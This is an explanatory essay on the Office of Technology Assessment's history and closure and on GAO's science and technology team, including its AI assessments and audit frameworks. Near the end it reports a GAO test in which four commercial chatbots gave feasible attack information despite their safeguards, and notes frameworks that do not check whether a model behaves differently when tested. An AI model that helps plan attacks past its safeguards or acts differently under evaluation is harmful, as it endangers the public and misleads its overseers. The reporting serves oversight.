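# GAO's Science and Technology Team as Partial Successor to the Office of Technology Assessment

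## What was the Office of Technology Assessment, and why did it close?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a small agency of the US Congress that studied the likely effects of new technologies for congressional committees. Congress created it in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. Since January 2019, the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA) team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has done part of the same work.

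OTA was one of four agencies that gave Congress its own information and analysis. GAO, then named the General Accounting Office, investigated how federal programmes were working. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, answered questions from members and committees, and the Congressional Budget Office did economic analysis. *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player*, an Associated Press profile (Reppert, 1988), described OTA as the smallest of the four.

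"Technology assessment" has no single authoritative definition. Broadly, it means studying what a technology can do, its likely effects and the policy choices it raises. The 1972 Act required OTA to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) treats that phrase as the working definition.

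### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the early 1960s the federal research budget was growing fast, and Congress had to vote on programmes that few of its members could judge. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained in 1963 that committees got their expert advice from the scientists who had conceived the programmes and would spend the money. That October Representative Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on science, research and development, opened hearings on where Congress could get better advice. Charles Mosher of Ohio, the subcommittee's senior Republican, later told the House that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

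Daddario also had a more ambitious aim. He wanted the office to warn Congress early about the side effects of technology, especially pollution. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) describes the objections he faced. An economist told the subcommittee that nobody could work out the effects of technology in advance and that Congress should simply charge polluters a fee. Industry critics talked of "technology arrestment". Daddario insisted that he had no plan to regulate anything, and he and his allies began to present the office as a source of information for Congress. This helped the bill pass, but it also made OTA easier to confuse with agencies that Congress already had.

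The confusion was already apparent when the House debated the bill in February 1972. Mosher tried to prevent it by arguing that GAO examined programmes "after the water is over the dam", while the new office would look ahead, and that CRS had neither the competence nor the habits for the job. Later in the debate, H.R. Gross of Iowa still asked why GAO could not just hire the few people the work needed.

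Jack Brooks of Texas worried that the president would end up running OTA, because the original bill let him name four members of its governing board. Brooks's amendment filled the board with members of Congress. The House accepted the amendment and passed the bill by 256 to 118, with Democrats heavily in favour and Republicans split 76 to 79. President Nixon signed the bill on 13 October 1972.

Under the final Act, six senators and six representatives sat on the Technology Assessment Board, three from each party in each chamber. They appointed a director, who served a term of up to six years and sat on the board without a vote. An advisory council had ten outside members, plus the director of CRS and the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. Only a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could start an assessment. A chair could also do so on behalf of the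 committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members.

The council never had much influence. In early 1974 Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chairman, wanted a study of generic drugs for his own health subcommittee. The council was not due to meet for another month, so the board went ahead without it. The council's chairman resigned the following year.

### From request to report

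OTA staff often initiated full assessments by suggesting topics to committee aides and encouraging them to send a request. The committee's chair then made the request, usually together with the senior member of the other party. OTA staff checked whether they had the resources and whether interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan, and the director put a proposal to the board. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, found that board meetings averaged less than an hour. OTA staff and board members' aides did the hard bargaining beforehand.

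A small project team then took over, typically a project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant, and outside contractors did large parts of the work. The team convened an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, labour and consumer groups. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts, and its members did not have to agree. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process*, the agency sought a wide range of views and kept full responsibility for the conclusions. Panels therefore had no veto, though Warner thought they should.

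As many as 75 to 100 outside reviewers might then read the draft. The project team decided which criticisms to accept but had to send the director a memo listing the main ones and its replies. The board reviewed the report last, normally in about two weeks. OTA delivered the report to the committee that had asked for it, sent a summary to every member of Congress and released the full text to the public. In 1984 a full assessment took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost about $500,000 on average.

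OTA reports set out policy options with the arguments for and against each, but did not recommend any of them. Supporters of the 1972 bill had promised that OTA would not make recommendations, to reassure colleagues who feared a rival policymaker. Representative George Brown, who sat on the board, saw this as both a strength and a weakness, and told Reppert that OTA should at least have the chance to name the best option.

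OTA stayed small. Its appropriation rose from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to a peak of $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995, which the Congressional Research Service puts at $33.4 million in 2019 prices. Congress capped its staff employees at 143 from fiscal year 1985. OTA's own staff figure is about 200, apparently because it includes temporary specialists recruited for particular studies. Of the research staff, 58 per cent had doctorates. Over its lifetime OTA produced about 750 publications, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

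### How it gained trust, and from whom

OTA's early years went badly. Daddario, its first director, resigned in 1977. A *New York Times* columnist accused Kennedy of taking over the agency, and the board's Republican vice chair, Marjorie Holt, quit with the same complaint. Appropriators cut the budget. Erica Goldman recounts in *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that board members had their own aides working inside the office. The second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of priorities for study and lasted barely a year.

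John Gibbons, a physicist from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, directed OTA from 1979 to 1993. He ended cost overruns on contracts, surveyed committees every year about what they needed, and tried to keep OTA out of partisan fights. The board became less involved in hiring staff and choosing advisory panels.

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles popularly known as "Star Wars". OTA commissioned Ashton Carter, a former employee then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to examine whether beam weapons in space could provide such a shield. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence too remote to be a basis for national policy.

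On 4 June 1984 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, William Taft, asked OTA to withdraw the paper, which the Pentagon said was full of errors. Gibbons sent it, with the Pentagon's criticisms, to three outside reviewers: Charles Townes of the University of California at Berkeley, the retired Air Force general Glenn Kent and the former defence official William Perry. He followed their advice not to withdraw it.

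Warner objected that all three reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence. He had reason to question their independence, since Townes had publicly opposed Reagan's programme and Carter had thanked Kent by name in the paper's introduction. Critics also accused OTA of leaking secrets because it had published the paper after only an informal reading by an Army office. A Pentagon inquiry found nobody in the department deliberately at fault, and Kunkle concludes that the charges did not hold up.

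The disputed document was a background paper, a lesser kind of publication that did not need a board vote. It cost $29,700, $300 below the limit on what the director could spend without the board's approval. The episode is good evidence that OTA could refuse the Pentagon and survive, but much weaker evidence that OTA's full procedure was fair, because the paper had not gone through it.

In January 1988 Reppert reported that OTA had largely overcome conservative suspicions. But Senator Ted Stevens, the board's Republican vice chairman, still complained that the office had tried to become a focal point for dissidents, and that year Senator Jesse Helms called its missile defence work "pernicious and distorted".

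### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and promised a smaller government. In 1995 the House Appropriations Committee proposed to close OTA and leave any functions worth keeping to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), GAO or outside bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed instead to move the work into CRS, with about $15 million instead of $22 million and 50 fewer jobs. The House adopted his amendment with bipartisan backing, according to Sternberg's *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress, Draws From Both Sides*. (CRS states that the amendment did not pass, but it also quotes a Senate report saying that the House adopted it, so the statement can only be true of the final law.) The Senate Appropriations Committee rejected the transfer because it thought the merger would damage CRS. OTA closed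 on 29 September 1995.

One explanation is political hostility. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) blames the conservative movement and Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House. The timing fits this explanation. The standard complaints about OTA went back to the 1970s, and Congress had just given the office its largest appropriation ever in cash terms, but the majority had changed. There was also animus towards OTA. A 1980 book by the journalist Donald Lambro had attacked its studies as shoddy and slanted towards Kennedy's views, and others shared Helms's opinion.

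Hostility alone does not explain the closure. Houghton and Henry Hyde, both Republicans, fought to preserve OTA's function, and even the 1984 Heritage paper had recommended reform rather than closure. Ron Packard, the Republican who led the case for abolition in the House, praised OTA's "good, solid professionals" and called the closure "legislative rightsizing". The budget motive was probably sincere, though the sum was tiny by federal standards and Houghton's plan would have saved about a third of it while preserving the work.

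Goldman, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, holds that OTA closed because too few members of Congress used it. The office's design makes this plausible. OTA did full assessments for committees, so most members could never order one, and critics complained that it served a narrow constituency. In 1979 the chairman of the Senate subcommittee that handled OTA's budget relayed colleagues' complaints that its studies gathered dust in a warehouse. But there is also substantial evidence of demand. By 1988 OTA was running about 30 assessments at a time, many of its studies had the support of more than one committee, and any member could ask for a briefing or a background paper. A House majority also voted to keep the work going in some form. Weak demand explains why OTA was easy to cut, but not why the cut came in 1995, since demand had been no stronger when budgets were rising.

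Another complaint was that OTA's reports came too late. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee from 1995, said in 2001 that they often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. Studies took about 18 months, so this must sometimes have been true, and OTA's briefings and testimony only partly made up for it. But faster studies would have made OTA look even more like a duplicate of CRS. Kunkle, writing while OTA's fate was still undecided, pointed out that long studies were the main thing that still distinguished the two.

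The central charge against OTA in the 1995 debate was duplication, more than slowness. Packard told the House that CRS and GAO "can do the same thing as OTA". Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO was an organisation of auditors and accountants, not scientists. The later record supports Inouye on this point, since GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until November 2002, after Congress had told it to run a pilot. Most likely, the new majority wanted to cut Congress's own spending, and OTA had too few committed users to make closing it politically risky.

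Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the 1972 Act, which was still law when the Congressional Research Service reviewed it in April 2020. The board, the council and the director's post were vacant, but Congress could have filled them without passing a new founding law. The House tried to revive OTA this way in 2019 by voting $6 million for it, but the final spending act left the money out.

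## How does GAO's team work, and how does it differ from the old office?

While the 1972 Act was unused, Congress gave GAO part of OTA's work through annual spending bills. In a 2002 conference report, the explanatory text that goes with a final bill, lawmakers told the Comptroller General to set money aside for a pilot programme in technology assessment. By early 2006 GAO had produced four assessments, on biometrics at the border, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, wildfires and cargo containers. The STAA plan that GAO (2019) gave its appropriators lists no further assessment until July 2010.

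Technology assessment became a permanent part of GAO's work in fiscal year 2008, as Senate appropriators had recommended. That year's spending act let GAO use up to $2.5 million of its salaries and expenses money for assessments, about an eighth of OTA's peak budget before adjusting for inflation. GAO also created the post of Chief Scientist. But the operation stayed small, and before 2019 the unit responsible published only one to three major assessments a year.

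In 2018 another conference report encouraged GAO to create a "more prominent office" for science and technology, and GAO launched STAA on 29 January 2019. STAA has no founding law of its own because GAO's leaders formed it by rearranging staff, and a future Comptroller General could presumably undo it the same way. The law that created OTA is still in force, but the office no longer has funding.

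### Four groups, three of them inherited

STAA began with 49 staff in four groups, three of which GAO moved from other teams. The technology assessment and engineering sciences groups both came from GAO's research methods team. Scientists and engineers in the technology assessment group write the assessments and answer technical questions from members and committees of Congress. Analysts in the engineering sciences group use guides that GAO publishes to check whether federal agencies' cost estimates, schedules and judgements of a technology's readiness are sound. The White House budget office used one of these guides as the basis for its own guidance on estimating the cost of large projects.

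The programme oversight group came from GAO's natural resources team, and its policy analysts audit federal research programmes. Only the Innovation Lab was new. It builds data tools, mostly for GAO's auditors. In 2024, one of these tools helped an audit team identify $1.17 trillion in federal awards at risk because of weak financial controls.

Only the technology assessment group does what OTA did. Much of STAA's work would have been recognisable to a GAO auditor in 1995.

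### How GAO makes an assessment

GAO published its method for technology assessments in its *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021), a guide for its own staff that it revised after a year of public comment.

Members or committees of Congress can request an assessment, Congress can require one by law, or the Comptroller General can start one on their own authority. Across GAO as a whole, work started by the Comptroller General took only 3 per cent of the resources spent on studies in fiscal year 2018. Requests and legal mandates took the rest.

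STAA often starts technology assessments itself, however, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), a progress report that appropriators requested. It does so to serve several committees at once on an emerging subject. Its 2023 assessment of fusion energy, for example, was meant for four committees and eight individual members who had shown an interest. Starting its own assessments gives STAA more freedom than OTA's director had, but less security, because requests and mandates take priority over work that GAO starts itself.

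Staff first meet with any requesters to agree on the scope. They consider how far the technology has developed, whose expertise they need and whether policy options would be appropriate. They then do initial research, consult GAO's own specialists, agency officials and outside experts, and write a work plan.

GAO draws its main evidence from a literature review and from interviews with agency staff and independent experts. When the subject warrants it, GAO also holds a one- or two-day meeting of experts. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine help find the experts and convene the meetings, under a contract that dates from 2001. By September 2022, STAA had drawn on 280 experts for 19 assessments, according to an earlier update by GAO (2022). That is about 15 per assessment, close to the size of an OTA advisory panel, but an OTA panel met two or three times during a study.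 GAO keeps in touch with its experts as it drafts, and some of them later review the result.

GAO's earlier assessments covered a technology's policy implications, but STAA did not begin to set out policy options until November 2019, after members of Congress, staff and outside experts had asked for them. To develop options, the team first states a policy objective. It then gathers evidence, identifies possible options, chooses the dimensions on which to compare them, and analyses each one. If the team decides not to set a policy objective, the report has no options.

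The options are for policymakers in general, who may be legislators, agencies, standards bodies or companies. GAO does not endorse any of the options, and in this it has come to follow OTA's practice almost exactly. Its 2023 assessment of regenerative medicine, which aims to restore or replace damaged cells, tissues and organs, offered 11 options. One was to give smaller companies better access to regulatory experts in the federal government.

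GAO then checks the facts internally and sends the draft to the relevant federal agencies and to outside reviewers from industry, universities, government and non-profit groups. No board of legislators has to approve the draft.

### How an audit differs

In a performance audit, GAO judges how well a federal agency runs a programme and usually recommends changes. The agency states whether it agrees, and GAO tracks whether the agency makes the changes. GAO does not follow up on an assessment in this way because an assessment contains no recommendations.

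Some audits involve a good deal of science. For a 2023 report, GAO bought 12 prenatal supplements and had an accredited laboratory test them. In 11 of the 12, at least one nutrient was above or below the amount on the label. GAO recommended that Congress consider giving the Food and Drug Administration more authority. The work took less than nine months.

STAA both audits programmes and looks ahead, two jobs that Mosher wanted to keep apart in 1972. One benefit of combining them is that people who understand federal programmes sit beside people who understand the science. It also means that scientists spend time on other teams' audits. In 2024 STAA contributed expertise to 212 GAO reports and issued six technology assessments of its own.

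### Growth and output

STAA doubled to 98 staff in fiscal year 2020. In 2022, GAO expected the team to have 149 staff by that September, but it had 136. The team had 166 by the end of fiscal year 2024, and GAO planned to reach 175 in 2025 if Congress provided the money.

From 2019 to February 2025, STAA issued 32 technology assessments and 53 Science & Tech Spotlights, two-page explainers that usually take about three months. STAA introduced the Spotlights in its first year to meet a need for faster answers, which critics thought OTA had failed to meet. In November 2024, GAO added a report on technologies about ten years away, starting with gene editing, making semiconductor crystals in space, and biodegradable plastics.

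Much of STAA's help never appears in a report. In 2024 it gave more than 90 technical consultations to over a dozen committees and more than 20 members or their staff. Some took as little as 24 hours. That summer its experts briefed a committee chair's staff before a hearing on risky life sciences research and drafted questions for the witnesses. GAO also has senior officials contact members who do not lead any committee. Most members could never order a study from OTA, and this outreach is a sensible response to that weakness.

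STAA had also issued 67 audits with 210 recommendations. Agencies had agreed with 194 of these and carried out 94, or 45 per cent of the total. By September 2022, they had carried out 36 of 147, or 24 per cent. Some of the improvement is probably due to the passage of time, since agencies can take years to act.

These are all GAO's own counts, and they measure output rather than influence. The 94 recommendations come closest to showing an effect, but only on agencies, not on what Congress understood or decided. There is no comparable figure for the technology assessments, which are the part of the work that replaces OTA's.

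STAA looks smallest beside OTA in the number of assessments it runs at once. It had seven or nine under way in early 2025 (GAO gives both numbers), while OTA had about 30 in 1988. STAA has more staff than OTA's cap allowed, but many of them are auditors, cost analysts and data scientists.

| | OTA | STAA |
|---|---|---|
| Governing body | A board of 12 members of Congress, six from each party | The Comptroller General, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms |
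| Who sets the agenda | Committee chairs, the board, or the director in consultation with the board | Congress, through requests and laws, and the Comptroller General |
| Staff | At most 143 employees, or about 200 people with temporary specialists | 166 at the end of fiscal year 2024, with 175 planned for 2025 |
| Products | Long assessments, background papers, case studies, briefings | Assessments, two-page Spotlights, audits, best-practice guides, consultations |
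| Outside experts | A panel of 12 to 20 for each assessment, plus as many as 75 to 100 reviewers | Interviews, expert meetings and outside reviewers, plus a standing council of 23 advisers |
| Power to audit | None | Yes, with recommendations that GAO tracks |

The Polaris Council is a standing group of senior people from universities, industry and civil society that meets three times a year. In response to members' comments on its policy options, STAA made the options more specific and began to identify who could carry out each one. But the council only advises, and it has no legislators with a vote over what STAA does.

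### One head instead of a board

STAA answers to the Comptroller General rather than to a bipartisan board like OTA's, which has some advantages. STAA can start a study without a vote of legislators, and it has no chairman who could be accused of taking over the office, as critics accused Kennedy of doing at OTA. The Comptroller General, whom only Congress can remove, serves a single 15-year term, while OTA's director served a six-year term.

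The drawback is that no group of members of Congress has a direct stake in STAA. At OTA, a Republican who disliked a report could ask a Republican on the board about it. The benefit of having a board was limited, though, since it did not save OTA in 1995.

The president has a larger role at GAO than at OTA. Brooks's amendment kept presidential appointees off OTA's board, but the president chooses the head of GAO, subject to Senate confirmation. The main safeguard is a commission of ten members of Congress, from both parties and both chambers, that recommends candidates. The president does not have to wait for its advice, as the events of late 2026 showed.

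### GAO's budget and leadership since 2025

STAA's funding and leadership now depend on a dispute that has little to do with science. GAO reports on whether the executive branch has unlawfully withheld money that Congress voted to spend, a practice called impoundment. It has repeatedly found that the Trump administration did so. In September 2026 it found that cancelling $810 million without Congress's approval was illegal. Russ Vought, the White House budget director, replied that GAO had become "hyper partisan", as Krawzak reported in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (2026).

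House Republicans have twice tried to cut GAO's budget. For fiscal year 2026 they proposed $415.4 million, a cut of almost half, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025). The Senate voted to keep funding at $811.9 million, and Congress settled on that figure. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a fiscal year 2027 bill that would cut GAO's budget by $200 million, to $611.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). The bill would also bar GAO from suing over impoundment. According to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Legislative Branch* summary, it would eliminate more than 1,000 jobs, about a third of GAO's workforce.

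By November the outlook had improved. Heller reported in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (2026) that a newer bill would give GAO nearly 6 per cent more than in 2026. That comes to about $860 million, roughly $250 million more than the earlier proposal.

These sums are for GAO as a whole, and its leaders decide how much STAA gets. This gives STAA some protection, because Congress cannot close it by deleting a line in a spending bill, as it did with OTA. But STAA would be unlikely to escape a large cut to GAO. If GAO spread a 25 per cent cut evenly, a team of 166 would fall to about 125, fewer than it had in 2022. Technology assessments might lose more than their share, since audits that Congress has requested or required take priority over studies that STAA starts itself. Even the flat budget of 2026 left little room for growth after pay and prices rose. The figure of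 175 staff for 2025 was a planning target rather than an actual headcount.

STAA's leadership has been stable. GAO's July organisation chart (GAO, 2026) shows John Neumann, one of the two original managing directors, in charge of the team and Sterling Thomas as Chief Scientist. GAO's top leadership is less stable. Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as Comptroller General ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown, who has worked at GAO for more than 30 years, has been acting head since then. In July, acting officials also held the posts of chief operating officer and chief technology officer.

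A long vacancy at the head of GAO would not be unusual. Acting heads served at least two years in each of the last two vacancies, according to *The changing of GAO's guard* by the advocacy group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington. A vacancy also does less harm to GAO's independence than one might expect, because the law has the outgoing Comptroller General choose the acting one from GAO's staff.

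On 16 November 2026 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy for management at the White House budget office. The commission had hardly taken part. Heckman reported in *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader* (2026) that its members had 24 hours to find candidates, while the previous search took more than a year. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the committee handling the nomination, said that the commission had produced a nominee with support from both parties all three times it was used before.

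Ueland told senators "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*, 2026). He persuaded at least one Republican doubter, Senator John Curtis, that he would protect GAO's independence. The committee advanced him by 8 votes to 7 on party lines, according to the commentator Litman (2026). At the start of December he was waiting for a full Senate vote, and the retiring Republican Thom Tillis was refusing to let colleagues confirm him in a batch with other nominees (Heckman, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*, 2026). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, has promised a bipartisan process if the vote takes place after the majority changes in January (Heckman, *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*, 2026).

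If the Senate confirms him, Ueland could lead GAO until 2041. Committees could still order studies from STAA regardless of his views, and outside experts would presumably still review the drafts. He would have most discretion over the assessments that STAA starts itself, which are meant to warn Congress early. Even if he used that discretion well, the Democrats who opposed him would have reason to wonder about the choice of subjects, and they would have no board on which to raise their concerns.

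## What has the team told Congress about AI?

GAO published a broad assessment of AI on 28 March 2018, ten months before it launched STAA. The assessment sorted AI into three waves, a scheme that GAO repeated in *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). First-wave systems follow rules written by experts. Second-wave systems learn their own rules from data, and GAO put the AI of the time in this group. Third-wave systems would adapt to new situations and explain their reasoning to users. Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request, doesn't fit neatly into the second or third wave. It adapts far better than earlier systems did, but it grew out of second-wave methods and its explanations of its reasoning are unreliable.

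STAA's early AI assessments each examined AI in one field. Reports in 2019 and 2020 covered machine learning in drug development and patient care, and one in 2023 covered its use in modelling storms, floods and wildfires. GAO then turned to the technology itself, with a series on generative AI and later work on AI agents, which carry out multistep tasks with little supervision. STAA shares much of GAO's AI work with other teams, especially the Information Technology and Cybersecurity team.

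### The AI Accountability Framework

By 2021 the White House, the Defense Department and dozens of foreign governments had adopted principles for AI, but GAO found little guidance on how an outsider could check whether anyone followed them. In response, STAA and GAO's strategic planning office published the AI Accountability Framework in June 2021 for federal agencies and their auditors.

GAO did the work between February 2020 and June 2021. On 9 and 10 September 2020 the Comptroller General held a forum of experts from government, industry, universities and non-profit groups. GAO staff also reviewed the literature and interviewed auditors, programme managers, developers and civil liberties advocates. They counted a practice as "key" if at least two independent sources described it as important. Forum participants then reviewed the draft. The two-source rule is a modest test because it measures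 whether experts agree on a practice, not whether agencies that follow it end up with better systems.

The framework has four principles, which GAO divided into 31 key practices.

| Principle | Key practices | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 9 | For the organisation: goals, roles, values, workforce, stakeholders, risk management. For the system: specifications, legal compliance, transparency |
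| Data | 8 | For building models: sources, reliability, categories, choice of variables, synthetic or filled-in data. For running the system: links between data streams, bias, security and privacy |
| Performance | 9 | For each component: documentation, metrics, testing, outputs. For the whole system: documentation, metrics, testing, bias, human supervision |
| Monitoring | 5 | For continuing operation: planning, drift, traceability. For future use: whether the system is still useful, and when the agency may expand it |

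Each practice comes with questions to consider and a set of audit steps. The steps are usually to collect the documents, review them, and then interview the people involved.

### A worked example

Suppose a federal agency uses a model to screen applications for a disability benefit. The model gives each application a risk score, and staff investigate applications with high scores before paying benefits.

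An auditor would start with governance, beginning with the agency's goals. GAO wants a goal to make clear what the agency will achieve, who will do it, how and by when, so "reduce improper payments" would be too vague. The auditor would collect the agency's plans, check the goals against that standard, and ask managers, developers and civil liberties advocates whether they understand them. The auditor would also look for an official with the authority to correct the model, and for a plan that separates the old risk of benefit fraud from the new risks of the model. If the agency bought the model, its contract should give enough access to the data, the model and its parameters, because much of the rest of the audit could not go ahead without it.

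The data would need particular care, because the agency probably trained the model on its past investigations. If investigators had looked harder at some places or groups, the model would learn where they had looked. GAO describes this fault in predictive policing software. The auditor would trace where the data came from, sample the training data, and test statistically whether they are accurate, complete and representative of applicants.

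The auditor would also ask how the developers chose their variables, because a model that leaves out race can still be biased. GAO cites a health care model, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, that did not use race but estimated how much care people needed from their past spending. Black patients tended to spend less than white patients with the same needs, so the model failed to identify many who should have had extra help.

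GAO wants performance metrics that are precise, reproducible and tied to the programme's goals. Overall accuracy would be a poor choice. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 2,000 are ineligible. A model that flags 1,800 of the ineligible people and 5 per cent of everyone else is about 95 per cent accurate. It also flags 4,900 people who qualify, 73 per cent of those under investigation. Better metrics would include the number of these people and the delays they face. The auditor would compare error rates between groups, check how well the model performs on unfamiliar data, and find out whether the staff who review its scores ever overrule it.

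Monitoring matters because the model could start making errors even if no one changed it. If Congress changed the eligibility rules, for example, the model would still be based on data from the old ones. The agency should therefore decide in advance how much drift in the data or the model it will accept, and record what it finds and fixes. It should also check periodically that the model is still worth using, and set conditions for extending it to other programs, such as housing aid.

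GAO's framework sets no pass mark. An auditor could report that an agency never set a limit on wrongly flagged applicants, but the framework doesn't specify what that limit should be. That is reasonable in a guide meant for everything from medicine to defence, though it means an agency with excellent records and a mediocre model might do quite well in an audit.

### Where GAO has used it, and what it leaves out

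The best evidence that the practices are used is a 2024 audit of the Department of Homeland Security that STAA conducted with the Information Technology and Cybersecurity team. GAO's report on the audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, applied 11 of the 31 practices to a tool that detects personal information in shared data about cyber threats, and made eight recommendations. One was that the department's cybersecurity agency document how it tests the tool's performance, including its limitations, and another was that it set procedures and a timetable for monitoring the tool. GAO's web page for the audit lists both as open.

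Those two recommendations come almost directly from the framework's performance and monitoring practices, so the framework does work as an auditor's checklist. Other evidence is weaker. GAO was promoting its own guide when it presented the framework to Congress in testimony in 2023 and summarised its practices again in testimony on AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs. When GAO audited AI purchases in 2026, it measured agencies against White House guidance instead.

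None of the 31 practices deals with dangerous capabilities in frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. An auditor following the framework would not ask whether a model could help someone plan an attack, or whether it behaves differently when it is being tested. The framework's closest advice is to test whether a malicious user could make a system do something other than its intended purpose. That test suits a benefits model, which has one purpose, better than a general chatbot, which has no such limit. An agency that rents a chatbot from a large developer is also unlikely to obtain samples of its training data.

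At the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, GAO tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling their developers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, found that all four produced feasible information for an attack in under 12 hours, despite their safeguards. The developers replied that their products had improved since, and Anthropic objected to the comparison between models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO ran only one test per model, so the result shows that the safeguards can fail but not how often. Kevin Walsh, who explained the work for GAO, is a director in its Information Technology and Cybersecurity team, not in STAA.

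### A way to measure competitiveness

On 21 May 2026 STAA published a second framework, in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). GAO had received a request for a way to compare American AI capabilities with those of other countries. Its staff searched the literature and interviewed, surveyed and met experts. The framework that came out of this has four steps:

1. Choose the outcomes of AI competitiveness that matter to the policymaker.
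2. Identify indicators that measure or evaluate them.
3. Analyse the data.
4. Develop policy options and write the final product.

Analysts look for indicators in four "pillars": science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy. The pillars each have subdivisions, such as research and development, workforce, regulation, and investment.

In GAO's example, policymakers want to help American companies export AI. An analyst might choose influence over global technical standards as the outcome and rank the United States and its peers on it. The analyst would also choose the indicators, which could include how many leading posts each country's experts hold on standards committees. The ranking would then inform options for improving the American position.

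The ranking depends on the first step, because two analysts could follow GAO's method faithfully, pick different outcomes and rank the same countries differently. GAO is right that competitiveness has too many parts for one universal score. But a member of Congress who wanted to know in May 2026 whether the United States was ahead of China got a method for working it out and no answer.

### AI and cybersecurity

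GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published on 20 November, is much closer to what OTA used to produce. STAA led the project, according to *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment*, an entry in the database of EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies. The entry lists Walsh as one of three contacts, so this too was joint work. The team followed GAO's usual method, including an expert meeting that lasted several days.

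GAO found that AI mostly magnifies familiar kinds of attack. It makes fraudulent messages and faked audio or video more convincing and lets attackers work faster and at larger scale. Attackers have also begun to use AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign that broke into devices with stolen passwords. The victims had weak passwords and no second login check, so basic precautions would have prevented much of it.

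Defenders use AI to analyse network traffic, search source code for flaws and sort through large amounts of data. But there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defence, and the tools can give attackers new targets. Experts also told GAO about privacy problems, high costs, a shortage of skills, fragmented regulation and too little data sharing.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of experts, also found a lack of accepted ways to evaluate these capabilities. It concluded that attackers were likely to gain more than defenders in the near term. GAO's summary describes gains on both sides without comparing them, which is less useful to a committee deciding how urgently to act.

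GAO then set out 16 policy options under four goals.

| Policy goal | Options |
|---|---|
| Address gaps in guidance and practices | Harmonise cybersecurity requirements; share threat information better; close gaps in AI-related privacy risks; apply basic security practices better |
| Address research gaps | Study how to adopt AI safely for cybersecurity; improve how systems identify and manage AI agents; expand places to test AI |
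| Govern AI tools throughout their life | Keep a predictable fallback for critical functions; require human authorisation for consequential actions; buy AI according to risk; validate its output; check that it is worth the money; appoint a senior official for privacy risks; restrict autonomous and unpredictable AI in consequential functions until it has certification |
| Strengthen the workforce | Maintain current cybersecurity skills; build AI expertise |

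Some of these address complaints GAO had already heard. In September 2026, representatives of three critical infrastructure sectors told GAO that conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much harder (Geller, 2026, *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*), and harmonising the rules is the obvious response.

Under the fallback option, an organisation would keep rule-based tools or manual procedures ready for critical functions, and switch to them if its AI failed, became unavailable or behaved in ways at odds with its purpose. Rule-based tools are deterministic and behave predictably, whereas generative AI can give different outputs for identical inputs. A hospital, for example, could keep working this way if its AI security tool began locking out doctors.

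However, the hospital would have to pay for and test two systems, and its staff would have to stay in practice with the older one. The separate option on maintaining current skills therefore matters more than it might seem to. Fixed rules and manual checks would also work poorly against the fast, automated attacks that GAO describes. A fallback therefore protects better against a faulty tool than against a capable attacker, and whether it is worth paying for depends on which is the greater risk to the organisation.

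### What recommendations add

Two audits from 2026 went beyond policy options and recommended changes to particular agencies.

For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published in April, STAA and GAO's contracting specialists examined 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government. Federal agencies had reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024. White House guidance called for agencies to use an online repository to share what they learned about buying AI. Officials at all four agencies said they were not ready to share these lessons, because their own policies did not require them to collect them.

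GAO recommended that all four agencies change their policies, and they agreed. The change is modest, and 13 purchases cannot represent the whole government. But an agency that records which contract terms secured its rights to data, or which tests caught a fault, can help the next buyer avoid an expensive mistake.

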